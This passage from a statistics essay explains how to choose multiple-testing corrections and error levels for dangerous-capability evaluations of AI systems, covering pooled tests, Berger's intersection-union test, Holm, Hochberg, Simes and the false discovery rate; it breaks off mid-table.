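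An evaluator who holds up a release whenever any of the ten tests is significant is doing disjunction testing and, under Rubin's rule, should correct for multiple tests. If a significant result in one domain leads only to more testing in that domain, the evaluator is making ten separate decisions and can test each at the full 5%. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, warns against correcting for an "at least one" claim and then drawing only separate conclusions about each hypothesis, which sacrifices statistical power for no reason. OpenAI's study has some of this problem, since the researchers corrected across all the comparisons and then discussed accuracy, completeness and the other metrics separately.

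However, Rubin's rule can't justify the all-clear claim. His error rates concern wrongly rejecting a null hypothesis, but under this design an evaluator makes the all-clear claim after failing to reject one. Even the right correction therefore doesn't control the chance of missing a hazard.

Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, defends corrections against this line of argument. He argues that a Bonferroni correction lets researchers say which results are significant, contrary to the belief that they can conclude only that something in the set is. He is right about the mathematics. The correction limits the chance of any false rejection to 5% even if some of the nulls are false, so an evaluator who finds a significant result for chemistry at the 0.5% level can name chemistry. This does not refute Rubin's argument, because he can reply that a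 separate decision about chemistry never needed a guarantee covering the other nine domains.

Frane is most persuasive where a researcher needs only one of several results to succeed. If a drug company needs only one of five outcomes to gain approval, a useless drug has about a 23% chance of passing uncorrected tests. The philosopher Deborah Mayo applies the same reasoning to results that researchers search for and then report alone. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) illustrates her view with a researcher who runs 20 tests, finds one significant result and publishes only that one. Mayo counts the search as part of the procedure, so for her the relevant error rate is the chance of finding at least one such result in 20 tests, which is up to 64%. Rubin disagrees and ties the error rate to the inference that the researcher formally reports.

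Mayo's position seems safer for anyone reading a hazard claim, and it would apply to a critic who scans 50 comparisons for the most alarming one. But a developer who wants to release a system, unlike a drug company, would like to find nothing significant, so familywise control doesn't hinder them. The abuses to watch for are adding irrelevant tests to the battery and reporting only the analysis in which an alarm disappeared.

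The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known argument against routine correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). A correction that prevents false positives also hides real effects, and Rothman thought the harm outweighed the benefit. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, identify two assumptions that supporters of corrections make and Rothman rejected. The first is that all the nulls could plausibly be true together, so that chance explains many of the surprising results. The second is that nobody would want to investigate a result that chance could explain. Rothman thought scientists should investigate such results and accept that some investigations will find nothing. Rubin lists another epidemiologist, Sander Greenland, among the experts who agree that the error rate of a single test does not rise because a researcher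 also runs others.

Frane answers Rothman's objection to the first assumption by showing that the familywise error rate can nearly double with only two true nulls, so the problem doesn't depend on chance explaining everything. Rothman's objection to the second assumption applies well to hazard tests, at least when an alarm leads to a closer look and not to a permanent ban, because following up ten domains is manageable. Pawitan and Sjölander explain why geneticists had to choose differently. After years of failing to replicate claims about individual genes, geneticists began testing about a million genetic variants at once. They adopted a significance level of 5 in 100 million because they would otherwise have had far too many false leads to follow.

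Frane also advises researchers who want more power to collect more data instead of loosening the significance level. But more data can be hard to get. OpenAI kept its number of participants low because every new participant would learn something about making biological threats.

### How drug regulators treat safety outcomes

Drug regulators have long dealt with a similar problem, because a trial may record dozens of possible side effects. The international guideline E9, which the FDA publishes as its own guidance, says that researchers should always consider a correction for outcomes meant to show that a drug works, and explain in the analysis plan if they think none is necessary. For side effects, E9 says that corrections are appropriate when researchers use hypothesis tests, but that the Type II error "is usually of more concern". The null hypothesis is that the drug doesn't cause the side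 effect, so a Type II error is a missed harm.

E9 allows researchers to use p-values to flag differences that deserve attention in a long list of safety measurements. If they did not correct for multiple tests, they must interpret the flags with care. For showing that a drug causes no unacceptable harm, it recommends confidence intervals over hypothesis tests, because a wide interval shows when a trial had too few events to support a conclusion. To make a specific claim about safety, researchers need confirmatory evidence similar to what they need for a claim of benefit.

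E9 therefore does not support applying a strict correction to a list of hazard tests and treating the lack of significant results as evidence of safety. The comparison with medicine has limits. The main evidence on a drug's rare side effects often arrives after approval, when doctors can report them and a regulator can still withdraw the drug, but nobody can recall an openly published model.

### One pooled test

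An evaluator who keeps the hazard-absent nulls can avoid the correction by running a single pooled test. The evaluator combines the ten results into one summary measure, chosen in advance, and tests the intersection null once at the full 5%. E9 recommends reducing multiplicity in this way, by naming one primary variable or using a summary measure, before correcting for what remains. The TGA's *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), guidance from Australia's drug regulator, likewise says multiplicity is not a concern if researchers define the primary variable in advance and treat all secondary variables as supportive.

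The simplest pooled test divides each domain's estimated uplift by its standard error, adds up the ten results and divides the sum by √10. If the domains are independent and the system is harmless, the result follows a standard normal distribution. Small uplifts in every domain add up, while the random errors partly cancel. An uplift in only one domain is diluted because the other nine contribute only random error.

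The table gives the chance of at least one alarm for this test and for ten separate ones. In the second row, each domain's uplift is about a third of the uplift in the third row.

| True state of the system | Pooled test at 5% | Ten tests at 0.5% (Bonferroni) | Ten tests at 5% (no correction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift anywhere | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Small uplift in all ten domains | 80% | 31% | 89% |
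| Moderate uplift in one domain | 20% | 49% | 87% |
| Large uplift in one domain (4 standard errors) | 35% | 93% | 99% |

The pooled test is much better than separate tests with a Bonferroni correction at detecting a system that makes people slightly more capable at everything, as a generally better research assistant might. But it is poor at detecting a system that is dangerous in only one of ten domains. The separate tests do well only if the uplift in some domain is large. The choice therefore depends on the kind of hazard the evaluator expects. For a list as varied as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, a pooled test alone would be risky. Pooling makes more sense within one domain. The five stages in OpenAI's study all drew on the same skill of finding and understanding technical information, so a model that helped with one would plausibly help with the others.

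Other pooled tests give more weight to the strongest results. Fisher's method multiplies the p-values together and calculates how often chance alone would produce a product that small. Pawitan and Sjölander give the p-values for ten patient characteristics in a study of a cancer drug. The smallest are 0.007, for a measure of how well patients can function, and 0.013, for body weight. Neither is below 0.005, so nothing is significant after a Bonferroni correction. Fisher's method would give a combined p-value of about 0.04, which is significant at the 5% level. But this assumes that the ten measurements are independent, and body weight is clearly related to skin-fold thickness, which is also on the list. Results for hazard domains tested on the same participants would also be correlated, and the evaluator would have to allow for that.

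A significant pooled result doesn't identify the domain responsible. Evaluators can get both kinds of protection by giving half of the 5% to the pooled test and dividing the other half among the ten separate tests. The pooled test alone then has about 70% power in the table's second row, and the separate test for the affected domain has about 37% in the third. Each figure is lower than the power of the best single method for that row, but the evaluator relies less on guessing the right pattern.

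### Looser levels for each test

The evaluator can instead keep the ten tests separate and accept more false alarms. The next table uses the study with 80% power at the 5% level.

| Level for each test | Chance of missing a given hazard | Chance of flagging a harmless system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 54% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 11% | 65% |
| 20% | 5% | 89% |

An evaluator who can't recruit more people has to test at the 20% level to cut the chance of missing a given hazard to 5%, and would then flag almost nine in ten harmless systems. That may be tolerable if a flag leads only to another two weeks of testing in one domain. If a flag blocked release, the rule would be useless because hardly any system would pass. The right balance depends on the loss ratio, which is the loss from deploying a hazardous system divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one.

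Unlike the pooled test, separate tests at a looser level work well for an uplift confined to one domain, and they show which domain to investigate. They also detect a small uplift spread over all the domains, but mostly because many tests give many chances for an alarm. At the 5% level, each test alone would miss such an uplift about 80% of the time, so the evaluator could easily investigate the one domain that raised an alarm, find little and overlook the general pattern.

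### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval for each domain gives the reader more information than "not significant". In the earlier study, the uplift of concern is 2.486 standard errors. If the estimate is zero, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.645 standard errors, so the data exclude the uplift of concern. If the estimate is 1.5 standard errors, the result is still not significant, even without a correction, but the upper bound is 3.145, so the data are compatible with an uplift about a quarter larger than the uplift of concern.

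In this study, an estimate below about 0.84 standard errors excludes the uplift of concern, one above 1.645 raises an alarm at the 5% level, and anything in between is inconclusive. A Bonferroni correction raises the alarm threshold to 2.576. This more than doubles the width of the inconclusive range, where an evaluator could mistake a result for evidence of safety.

Frane notes that reporting intervals doesn't remove the multiple-testing problem. If an evaluator publishes ten independent 95% intervals, the chance that all ten contain their true values is only about 60%. Whether the evaluator should widen them depends, as with tests, on the claim. An evaluator who picks the highest of the ten estimates and calls it a hazard should allow for having searched for it. Intervals can't detect uplift that the data are too sparse to show, whether it is concentrated or spread out, but they do show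 when a study was too small to rule out either kind.

An evaluator can keep using tests of the hazard-absent null to flag domains for follow-up, at a significance level set by how much follow-up is feasible, and use the upper bounds to decide whether to clear each domain. Comparing an upper bound with a margin set in advance tests the hazard-present null, so clearing a domain no longer depends on a failure to detect a hazard.

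## Clearing every domain when the tests look for safety

Suppose the evaluator in the running example tests all ten domains against the hazard-present null, each at the 5% level, and makes the all-clear claim only if every test rejects its null. A three-line proof shows that the chance of a false certification is then at most 5%, so the evaluator doesn't need to apply the Bonferroni correction again.

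### The union null

The all-clear claim is false if even one capability is present, so its null hypothesis joins the ten hazard-present nulls with "or". Write p₁ to p₁₀ for the system's true success rates in the ten domains. Then

null hypothesis: p₁ ≥ 1% or p₂ ≥ 1% or … or p₁₀ ≥ 1%  
alternative: p₁ < 1% and p₂ < 1% and … and p₁₀ < 1%

This is a union null, which is true if the system has at least one of the ten capabilities. To reject it, the evaluator has to reject the null hypothesis for each capability.

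A test that works this way is called an intersection-union test. The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* contrast it with the union-intersection test, which suits the intersection null of the uplift studies, where one rejection is enough to reject it.

### Berger's result

Berger (1980) proved in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* that an intersection-union test has an error rate of at most 5% if each of its component tests does. The proof for the ten hazard tests is as follows.

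1. Suppose the system has at least one of the ten capabilities. Pick one that it has, and call its domain d.
2. The evaluator makes the all-clear claim only if all ten tests clear their domains, so whenever that happens, the test for d has cleared d.
3. The chance that all ten tests clear is therefore at most the chance that the test for d clears, which is at most 5%.

In symbols, P(all ten clear) ≤ P(test d clears) ≤ 0.05.

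The argument uses only the test for d, so the limit holds whether the ten tests are independent, share a fault or duplicate one another. The tests can also have different levels, in which case the limit for the battery is the highest of them. A single test at the 20% level raises the limit to 20%, however strict the other nine are. The limit applies to a system whose capabilities are fixed. The probability that a new system has at least one listed capability can still grow with the length of the list.

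Adding a test to this battery can only make the all-clear claim harder to reach, so the usual worry about many tests doesn't apply.

Berger also showed that for one-sided standards the limit is usually exact, meaning that some systems get arbitrarily close to it. The worst case is a system that only just fails one standard and easily meets all the others. In the running example, this is a system with a success rate of exactly 1% in cyber and zero everywhere else. It passes the cyber test if it fails all 300 attempts, which has probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and it always passes the other nine tests. If the system has two capabilities at exactly 1% and the tests are independent, the chance of a false certification falls to 0.24%, and with three it falls to 0.012%.

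Because the worst case is close to 5%, the individual tests cannot be loosened. If each of ten tests ran at the 74% level, the chance of all ten erring together would be about 5% (0.74¹⁰), and each test would need only 30 clean attempts, or 300 in total. But a system with a 1% success rate in one domain and zero in the others would receive the all-clear 74% of the time, because 300 clean attempts spread evenly over ten domains show only that the *average* success rate is below 1%.

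### Buying upholstery fabric

Berger developed the test for acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects a sample of a product and decides whether to accept it. The buyer mainly worries about accepting a bad product. The probability of doing so is called the consumer's risk, and it corresponds to false certification. The producer's risk, which corresponds to a false alarm, is the probability that the buyer rejects a good product. Berger's null hypothesis is that the product fails at least one standard, so the consumer's risk is the Type I error rate.

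For example, the American Society for Testing and Materials set nine standards for upholstery fabric. The fabric had to withstand a pull of 50 pounds, a tearing force of 6 pounds and 15,000 cycles of abrasion. Another standard limited shrinkage to 5% and stretching to 2%. Four standards covered how well the colour resisted water, dry rubbing, wet rubbing and light, and the last covered flammability. A buyer who tests each property at the 5% level, and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests, has a consumer's risk of at most 5%.

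Berger points out that a realistic statistical model of all nine measurements together would be very difficult to write down, because some are counts, others vary continuously, and several are probably correlated. But it is fairly easy to construct a valid test for each property alone, and the theorem requires only that. The same is true of a hazard battery. If the cyber test counts solved hacking puzzles and the biology test compares two groups of novices in a laboratory, nobody can say with confidence how the errors of the two tests are related, but the all-clear claim does not require knowing this.

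The flammability standard closely resembles a hazard test. In the version in *Hypothesis Testing*, the fabric must pass the flame test more than 95% of the time. A buyer who allows no failures would need 59 samples in a row to pass to conclude this at the 5% level, because fabric with a pass rate of exactly 95% would do that 4.8% of the time. The test in the running example is the same, with "catches fire" replaced by "completes the proxy task" and 5% by 1%.

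Berger noted that the method was simple and that he had not found it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control. An earlier proposal by Wilkinson looked similar but assumed independent tests. Statisticians have since used intersection-union tests in medicine. *Intersection-Union Tests* (Berger, 2016) lists uses such as finding the highest dose of a drug that patients can tolerate and showing that two drugs are equivalent.

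### When the evaluator clears domains one by one

The argument so far depends on an all-or-nothing decision. Suppose instead that the developer has a separate safety filter for each domain and removes a filter as soon as the evaluator clears that domain. A wrong clearance in chemistry then causes harm regardless of the results in the other nine domains. A system with all ten capabilities at the threshold has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result, and this is now the chance of a harmful mistake. The evaluator therefore needs to correct for multiple testing to control the familywise error rate.

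Rubin, whose rule came up in the discussion of uplift studies, might treat these as ten individual decisions and leave each test at 5%. That is reasonable if a different body is responsible for each domain. But here one developer removes all the filters from one system, and the public is exposed to every mistake. If the safety case lists the cleared domains, a reader will want to know how likely the list is to contain an error.

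Several methods control this rate. Suppose the ten tests give the p-values below, calculated for a true rate of exactly 1%. The last domain's p-value is high because the testers stopped after only 160 clean attempts.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 |
| 4 | 0.0055 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 |
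| 5 | 0.006 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 |
| 9 | 0.024 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 |

The evaluator would clear nine domains with no correction and three with the Bonferroni correction. *StatClaim* (2026) describes software that uses Lean, a program for verifying proofs, to check the argument behind this correction. Lean verifies the step from the error rates of the separate tests to the error rate of the whole set, but the separate rates are assumed. Likewise, in a battery of ten hazard tests, the arithmetic of combining the tests is the most reliable part of the claim.

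Holm's procedure goes through the domains from the smallest p-value to the largest. It compares the smallest with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on, and stops at the first p-value over its limit. In the table it stops at the eighth domain, so it clears seven. It never clears fewer domains than Bonferroni, and it gives the same guarantee however the p-values depend on one another.

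To see why, suppose the system has exactly three of the ten capabilities. When the procedure reaches the first of those three domains, all three are still uncleared, so the limit is at most 5% divided by three, or about 1.67%. A wrong clearance can therefore happen only if at least one of the three has a p-value at or below 1.67%. The chance of that is at most three times as large, or 5%.

Holm's procedure is a special case of closed testing, a general method for controlling the familywise error rate. The evaluator lists every combination of capabilities that the system might have, which for ten domains gives 1,023 combinations, from each capability alone up to all ten together. To clear chemistry, the evaluator has to reject each of the 512 combinations that include chemistry, testing each at the 5% level. The capabilities that the system actually has form one of the 1,023 combinations.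 Any wrong clearance requires rejecting that combination, which happens at most 5% of the time because the system does have those capabilities.

The evaluator can choose how to test each combination. Using a Bonferroni test for every combination gives Holm's procedure, so the evaluator doesn't have to check all 1,023 combinations individually. The Simes test has more power. For a combination of k domains, it rejects if the smallest p-value is at most 5%/k, or the second smallest is at most twice 5%/k, and so on, or the largest is at most 5%. Using the Simes test for every combination gives Hommel's procedure.

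Hochberg's procedure is a simpler related method that uses the same limits as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value and works down. When it finds a p-value within its limit, it clears that domain and every domain with a smaller p-value. In the table, the tenth p-value is above its limit but the ninth is within its own (0.024 against 0.025), so the procedure clears nine domains. This extra power depends on an assumption about how the tests are related.

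*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) uses Hochberg's procedure for a similar purpose. It certifies a quantum computer for a range of task shapes, one shape at a time, and sets a 5% limit on the chance that any shape falsely passes in one group of tests. Hochberg's procedure is valid here because the tests are independent or positively dependent, meaning roughly that they tend to err together. A second group of tests has its own 5% limit, so the total chance of a false pass is at most 10%. The method also certifies some untested shapes by assuming that performance never improves as the tasks get larger. An evaluator of hazards might similarly argue that a system which fails an easy proxy task would also fail a harder one. That may well be true, but none of the error rates includes the chance that such an assumption is wrong.

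Another option is to fix the order of the domains in advance, test each at the full 5%, and stop at the first one that doesn't clear. *StatClaim* explains that this works because any wrong clearance requires clearing the earliest domain in the order where the capability is present, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The result depends heavily on the order, since the evaluator clears nine domains if the one with the p-value of 0.200 comes last and none if it comes first. The method is therefore best when the evaluator already has a good idea which domains are safe, and it is invalid if anyone picks the order after seeing the results.

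### An apparent contradiction

Suppose all ten domains have 300 clean attempts, giving each a p-value of 0.049. Under Berger's result, the evaluator can make the all-clear claim at the 5% level. But neither Bonferroni nor Holm clears a single domain, because both require the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.005. This seems contradictory, since the claim that all ten capabilities are absent implies that each one is absent.

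Whether the tests need a correction depends on the decision rule, which resolves the contradiction. An evaluator who will clear either all ten domains or none can make a wrong clearance only if all ten tests pass, including the test for a capability that is present. That test passes at most 5% of the time, so the familywise error rate is at most 5% without a correction. An evaluator who wants the option of clearing some domains when others fail does need the correction.

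The evaluator has to decide in advance whether that option is worth having. Someone who fails one test and then clears the other nine domains at 5% has not followed the all-or-nothing rule, and faces the 40% risk again. Hochberg's procedure clears all ten domains if every p-value is at most 5%, and otherwise can still clear some of them on stronger evidence. An evaluator who can defend its assumption about dependence therefore loses nothing on the all-clear claim by using it. Holm's procedure makes the all-clear harder to reach, so the evaluator has to choose between a better chance of clearing all ten and the option of clearing only some.

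*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) defends the plain Bonferroni correction because it gives valid confidence intervals for every outcome at once, which Holm's and Hommel's procedures can't match. When the paper's analysis limited the set of tests to measures of success, Bonferroni led to a decision to ship 23.1% of the time, and Holm and Hommel did so about 4.5 percentage points more often. Without that restriction, Holm and Bonferroni performed nearly the same.

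For hazard tests, the intervals may matter more than the extra clearances, since readers can compare the intervals with their own thresholds. For ten upper bounds to all be correct with 95% probability, each must be a 99.5% bound. After 300 clean attempts, a 99.5% bound is about 1.75%, compared with 0.99% for an ordinary 95% bound.

### The expected number of wrong clearances

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one wrong clearance, so it does not distinguish one wrong clearance from ten. If each wrong clearance does separate harm, an evaluator may also want the expected number of wrong clearances, which is the sum of the tests' error probabilities. With ten capabilities at the threshold, each tested at the 5% level, the expected number is 0.5.

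The expected number of wrong clearances is 0.5 regardless of how the ten tests are related, but the familywise rate, which is the chance of at least one wrong clearance, varies. If the tests are independent, the familywise rate is 40%, and when errors occur there are usually only one or two. If a shared fault makes all the tests err together, the rate is 5%, but when an error occurs all ten clearances are wrong. An evaluator who looked only at the familywise rate would think the shared fault had made the battery safer.

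*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) recommends reporting both measures because they suit different questions. It simulates a school district that compares two groups of 100 pupils on 20 outcomes. When no outcome truly differs, uncorrected tests have a 64% chance of at least one false positive and produce one on average. Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of any false positive near 5%, but when three outcomes do differ, they detect only about 1.3 of them on average. In a hazard battery, a real effect is a safe domain, so missing the same share would leave more than half of the safe domains uncleared.

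The Bonferroni correction also limits the expected number of wrong clearances, to 0.05 in the running example. Holm's procedure controls only the familywise error rate, so the expected number of wrong clearances can exceed 0.05.

### Why a low false discovery rate is not enough

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a more lenient standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejected null hypotheses that are true. The share counts as zero if there are no rejections. In a hazard battery, this rate is the expected share of cleared domains in which the capability is present.

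Their procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% × 1/10, the second smallest with 5% × 2/10, and so on up to 5% for the largest. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then clears that domain and every domain with a smaller p-value. It clears nine of the ten domains in the table.

Controlling the false discovery rate allows more wrong clearances when there are more correct ones. *HDS 2. False discovery rate*, a set of course notes, explains that control at 10% allows one false discovery among 10, but ten among 100. A geneticist can accept ten useless leads if the other 90 are good, but a developer who wrongly removes the biology filter can't make up for it by having been right about nine other domains.

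A developer can also improve its result under this standard by adding domains in which the system is obviously safe. Suppose the system has five capabilities at exactly the threshold and is obviously safe in five other domains, with independent tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% then has a false discovery rate of 2.5%, but the chance of at least one wrong clearance is about 14%. If the developer adds 40 more obviously safe domains, the false discovery rate falls fivefold to 0.5%, yet each of the original five hazards becomes more likely to be wrongly cleared, and the chance of wrongly clearing at least one of them rises to about 21%.

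When Benjamini and Hochberg proposed their method, they wrote that familywise control is "often" not quite needed. The cases where they considered it important involve a conclusion drawn from the individual inferences. An all-clear claim is such a conclusion, and a single wrong clearance makes it false.

The method is more useful when the tests look for hazard. If a developer runs several hundred automated tests against hazard-absent nulls and sends every flag to a human expert, a false discovery is a false alarm, and the false discovery rate is the share of the expert's time that is wasted. The developer can sensibly plan that work by allowing at most one flag in ten to be a false alarm. When the tests look for safety, the danger is that the method can clear some domains and not others. It does no harm if the evaluator clears either all ten domains or none, because the Benjamini–Hochberg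 procedure clears all ten only if the largest p-value is at most 5%, which is the same condition as in the intersection-union test.

### Bonferroni and Simes for several capabilities

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, whose one-sided test the running example uses, also derive "Bonferroni and Simes corrections" for evaluating several capabilities at once. They don't specify in the abstract which claim each correction is for. This matters because the two corrections can support very different conclusions when each null hypothesis is that the hazard is present.

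When an evaluator clears domains one by one, the Bonferroni correction, with each of ten tests at 0.5%, limits the chance of wrongly clearing any of them to 5%. The correction is also valid for the all-clear claim, but much stricter than necessary, since it limits false certification to 0.5% when the evaluator asked for 5%. Each domain would need about 530 clean attempts instead of about 300. An evaluator who wants a 0.5% limit because the stakes are high can choose it openly, but it shouldn't be a side effect of having ten domains on the list.

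Misreading the Simes test is riskier. It tests an intersection null, and the intersection of ten hazard-present nulls is the hypothesis that the system has *all ten* capabilities. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that at least one capability is absent. If a system has nine of the capabilities in full but can't do the cyber task at all, 600 clean cyber attempts give a cyber p-value of about 0.002. This is below the 0.005 threshold, so the Simes test rejects whatever happens in the other nine domains. An evaluator who read the rejection as clearing all ten domains would certify this system every time.

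For the ten p-values in the table, the Simes test also rejects, although the evaluator has hardly any evidence about the tenth domain. The intersection-union test does not reject, because the p-value of 0.200 is above 5%.

The Simes test has two sound uses here. It can test the combinations in closed testing, which produces a list of cleared domains with a familywise guarantee if the tests are independent or positively dependent. It can also test the opposite intersection null, that the system gives no uplift in any domain. Rejecting that null raises an alarm, much as the pooled tests for uplift studies do. A single Simes rejection doesn't justify an all-clear claim in either use, so a safety case that cites a "Simes correction" should name the null hypothesis it rejects.

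### Is the test too cautious?

The main objection to the intersection-union test is that it almost never clears a system that is only just safe in many domains. If all the quantities lie exactly on the boundary and the tests are independent, the chance of passing is the significance level raised to the power of the number of tests (Perlman and Wu, 1999, *The Emperor's New Tests*). For ten tests at the 5% level, that is about one in ten trillion.

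Systems just inside the boundary hardly do better. A system with a success rate of 0.9% in every domain satisfies the all-clear claim, but it passes 300 attempts in each of the ten domains less than twice in a trillion. A system with a rate of 1% in cyber and zero elsewhere doesn't satisfy the claim, yet it passes 4.9% of the time. The test is therefore badly biased, which in statistics means that it is more likely to reject the null in some cases where the null is true than in some cases where it is false.

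In *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, Saikali and Berger (1998) accept that tests of this kind often have poor power, and construct alternatives with the same 5% limit. Their "rectangle test" handles two standards with independent tests. It divides the p-values from 0 to 50% into ten bands of five percentage points, and the product passes on both standards if both p-values fall in the same band. Two p-values below 5% are enough, as in the ordinary test, but so are two between 45% and 50%.

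The new test's error rate is at most 5%. If the product is exactly on the boundary for the first standard, its first p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It therefore has only a 5% chance of landing in the same band as the second p-value, whichever band that is. The new test passes every product that the ordinary test passes and some that it fails, so its power is higher everywhere.

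In a safety case, however, an evaluator using this test would clear both cyber and chemistry with p-values of 0.46 and 0.48, despite having almost no evidence about either domain. If further testing lowered the cyber p-value to 0.01, the two p-values would no longer be in the same band, and the evaluator would have to withdraw the clearance because the evidence of safety had improved.

Perlman and Wu criticize a family of such tests. One of them, by Berger, can lead to the conclusion that several averages are all positive even when every sample average is negative. In hazard testing, this would mean certifying a system after it had exceeded the threshold in every domain. Berger had conceded that the test was counterintuitive and perhaps mainly of theoretical interest. Berger and Hsu defended the approach more firmly, arguing that size, power and unbiasedness are more fundamental than intuition.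 Perlman and Wu quote this view and reply that such statements put the credibility of statistics at risk.

Perlman and Wu's argument is stronger, at least for certification. A clearance has to convince a sceptical reviewer, and no reviewer should accept one that better evidence of safety would overturn. The rectangle test's extra power also makes false certification more likely in some cases, though still within the 5% limit. For a system with two capabilities at exactly the threshold, which is more dangerous than a system with only one, the chance rises tenfold, from 0.25% to 2.5%.

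The gain is also too small to help much with ten domains. Saikali and Berger suggest combining tests of two standards at a time, which would give five pairs here. For a system on the boundary in all ten domains, this would raise the chance of passing from one in ten trillion to about one in 100 million.

An evaluator may require that better results never turn a pass into a fail. Among tests that meet this requirement, the ordinary intersection-union test has a strong claim to be the best. Berger used a 1952 theorem of Lehmann's to show that, under certain conditions, it is the most powerful of these tests. Saikali and Berger agree that this holds for normally distributed measurements, and they propose the rectangle test only for people willing to give up the requirement.

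Also, failing to clear a system at 0.9% in every domain is probably not much of a mistake. Someone who tries such a system once in each domain has about a 9% chance of succeeding at something, compared with 1% for the system at 1% in cyber alone. The all-clear definition counts the first system as safe and the second as hazardous because it checks each threshold separately. An evaluator who cares about the total should perhaps be glad that the first system rarely passes.

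The objection is much weaker for a system that is well below the threshold in every domain, though requiring ten passes still reduces power somewhat. Perlman and Wu's remedy for low power is to collect more observations. Here, that means making more attempts in each domain, which raises the chance of clearing a safe system without changing the 5% limit.

### Which error rate each claim needs

The methods in the table assume ten domains and a 5% error level. The tests use hazard-present nulls except in the last row.

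| Claim | Error rate to control | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| The system has none of the ten capabilities | Chance of rejecting the union null when it is true (false certification) | Intersection-union test: every test at 5%, and all must clear |
| The system lacks one capability, named in advance | Per-test error rate | That test at 5% |
| Every domain on this list of cleared domains is clear | Familywise error rate | Bonferroni (0.5% each), Holm, or a fixed order; Hochberg or Hommel if the tests are independent or positively dependent |
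| All ten upper bounds are correct | Chance that at least one bound is too low | Ten 99.5% bounds |
| Wrong clearances will average no more than a stated number | Expected number of wrong clearances | Per-test levels that add up to that number |
| Only a small share of the cleared domains are wrong | False discovery rate | Benjamini–Hochberg, but not as grounds for release |
| The system does not have all ten capabilities | Chance of rejecting the intersection null when it is true | Simes, if the tests are independent or positively dependent |
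| The system gives uplift in at least one domain | Chance of flagging a harmless system | Bonferroni or a pooled test, with hazard-absent nulls |

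## Setting the error levels from the cost of a missed hazard

An evaluator who requires ten clearances, each at the 5% level, keeps the chance of a false certification at or below 5%. The running example has so far used 5% only because it is the usual figure. According to a statistics textbook that the philosopher Richard Rudner quoted in 1953, researchers in practice used 1%, 5% and 0.3%, and there was "nothing sacred" about any of them.

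Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever considered the problem in that form.

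A test for bioweapons capability is more like the drug case than the buckle case. The evaluator needs a decision rule to turn that comparison into a significance level.

### The decision rule

Write L for the loss ratio, so that if needlessly delaying a safe system costs 1 unit, deploying a hazardous one costs L units. An evaluator who deploys therefore has an expected loss of L times the probability that the system is hazardous. An evaluator who delays has an expected loss equal to the probability that it is safe. Deploying is the better choice when

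L × P(hazardous) ≤ P(safe),

which is the same as

odds of hazard = P(hazardous) / P(safe) ≤ 1/L.

At a loss ratio of 100, the odds of hazard after testing must be at most 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%. The loss from a needless delay already includes the forgone benefits of release.

Test results change the odds through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result for a hazardous system divided by its probability for a safe one. The odds after testing are the prior odds, O₀, multiplied by this ratio. As Kaur shows, a clean result is therefore strong enough when

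likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O₀).

With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, a clean result has to be at least 100 times as likely from a safe system as from a hazardous one. If the prior probability of hazard is 10%, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the result only has to be about 11 times as likely.

Suppose each test in the running example clears a hazardous system 5% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. A safe system can fail because its success rate may be below 1% without being zero. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.05/0.90, or about 0.056. With a 10% prior, a clean result lowers the odds of hazard from 0.111 to 0.0062, a probability of about 0.6%. For a claim about one domain, the 5% level would then be strict enough for any loss ratio up to about 160.

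Rudner's argument addresses the cost of a mistake but not the prior probability that the hazardous capability is present. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, point out that philosophers who discuss the costs of error have largely neglected base rates, which are needed to set a threshold sensibly. In the single-domain example, raising the prior from 10% to 50% lowers the highest acceptable loss ratio from about 160 to 18 for the same test and clean result.

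### From one domain to a hundred

Suppose that hazards occur independently in the ten domains, each with a 10% prior probability, and that test errors are independent too. Out of 1,000 such systems, about 349 have no hazard and 651 have at least one. About 122 of the safe systems pass all ten tests, and so do about 8 of the hazardous ones. The probability that a system that passes all ten tests has at least one hazard is therefore 8 in 130, or about 6%.

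To calculate this for any number of domains, write o for the odds of hazard in one domain after its clean test, here 0.0062. The probability that the domain is safe is 1/(1 + o), so the probability that all m domains are safe is 1/(1 + o)ᵐ. The odds of at least one hazard are then

(1 + o)ᵐ − 1.

| List of domains | Chance of any hazard before testing | Chance after a clean battery | Highest loss ratio at which to deploy |
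|---|---|---|---|
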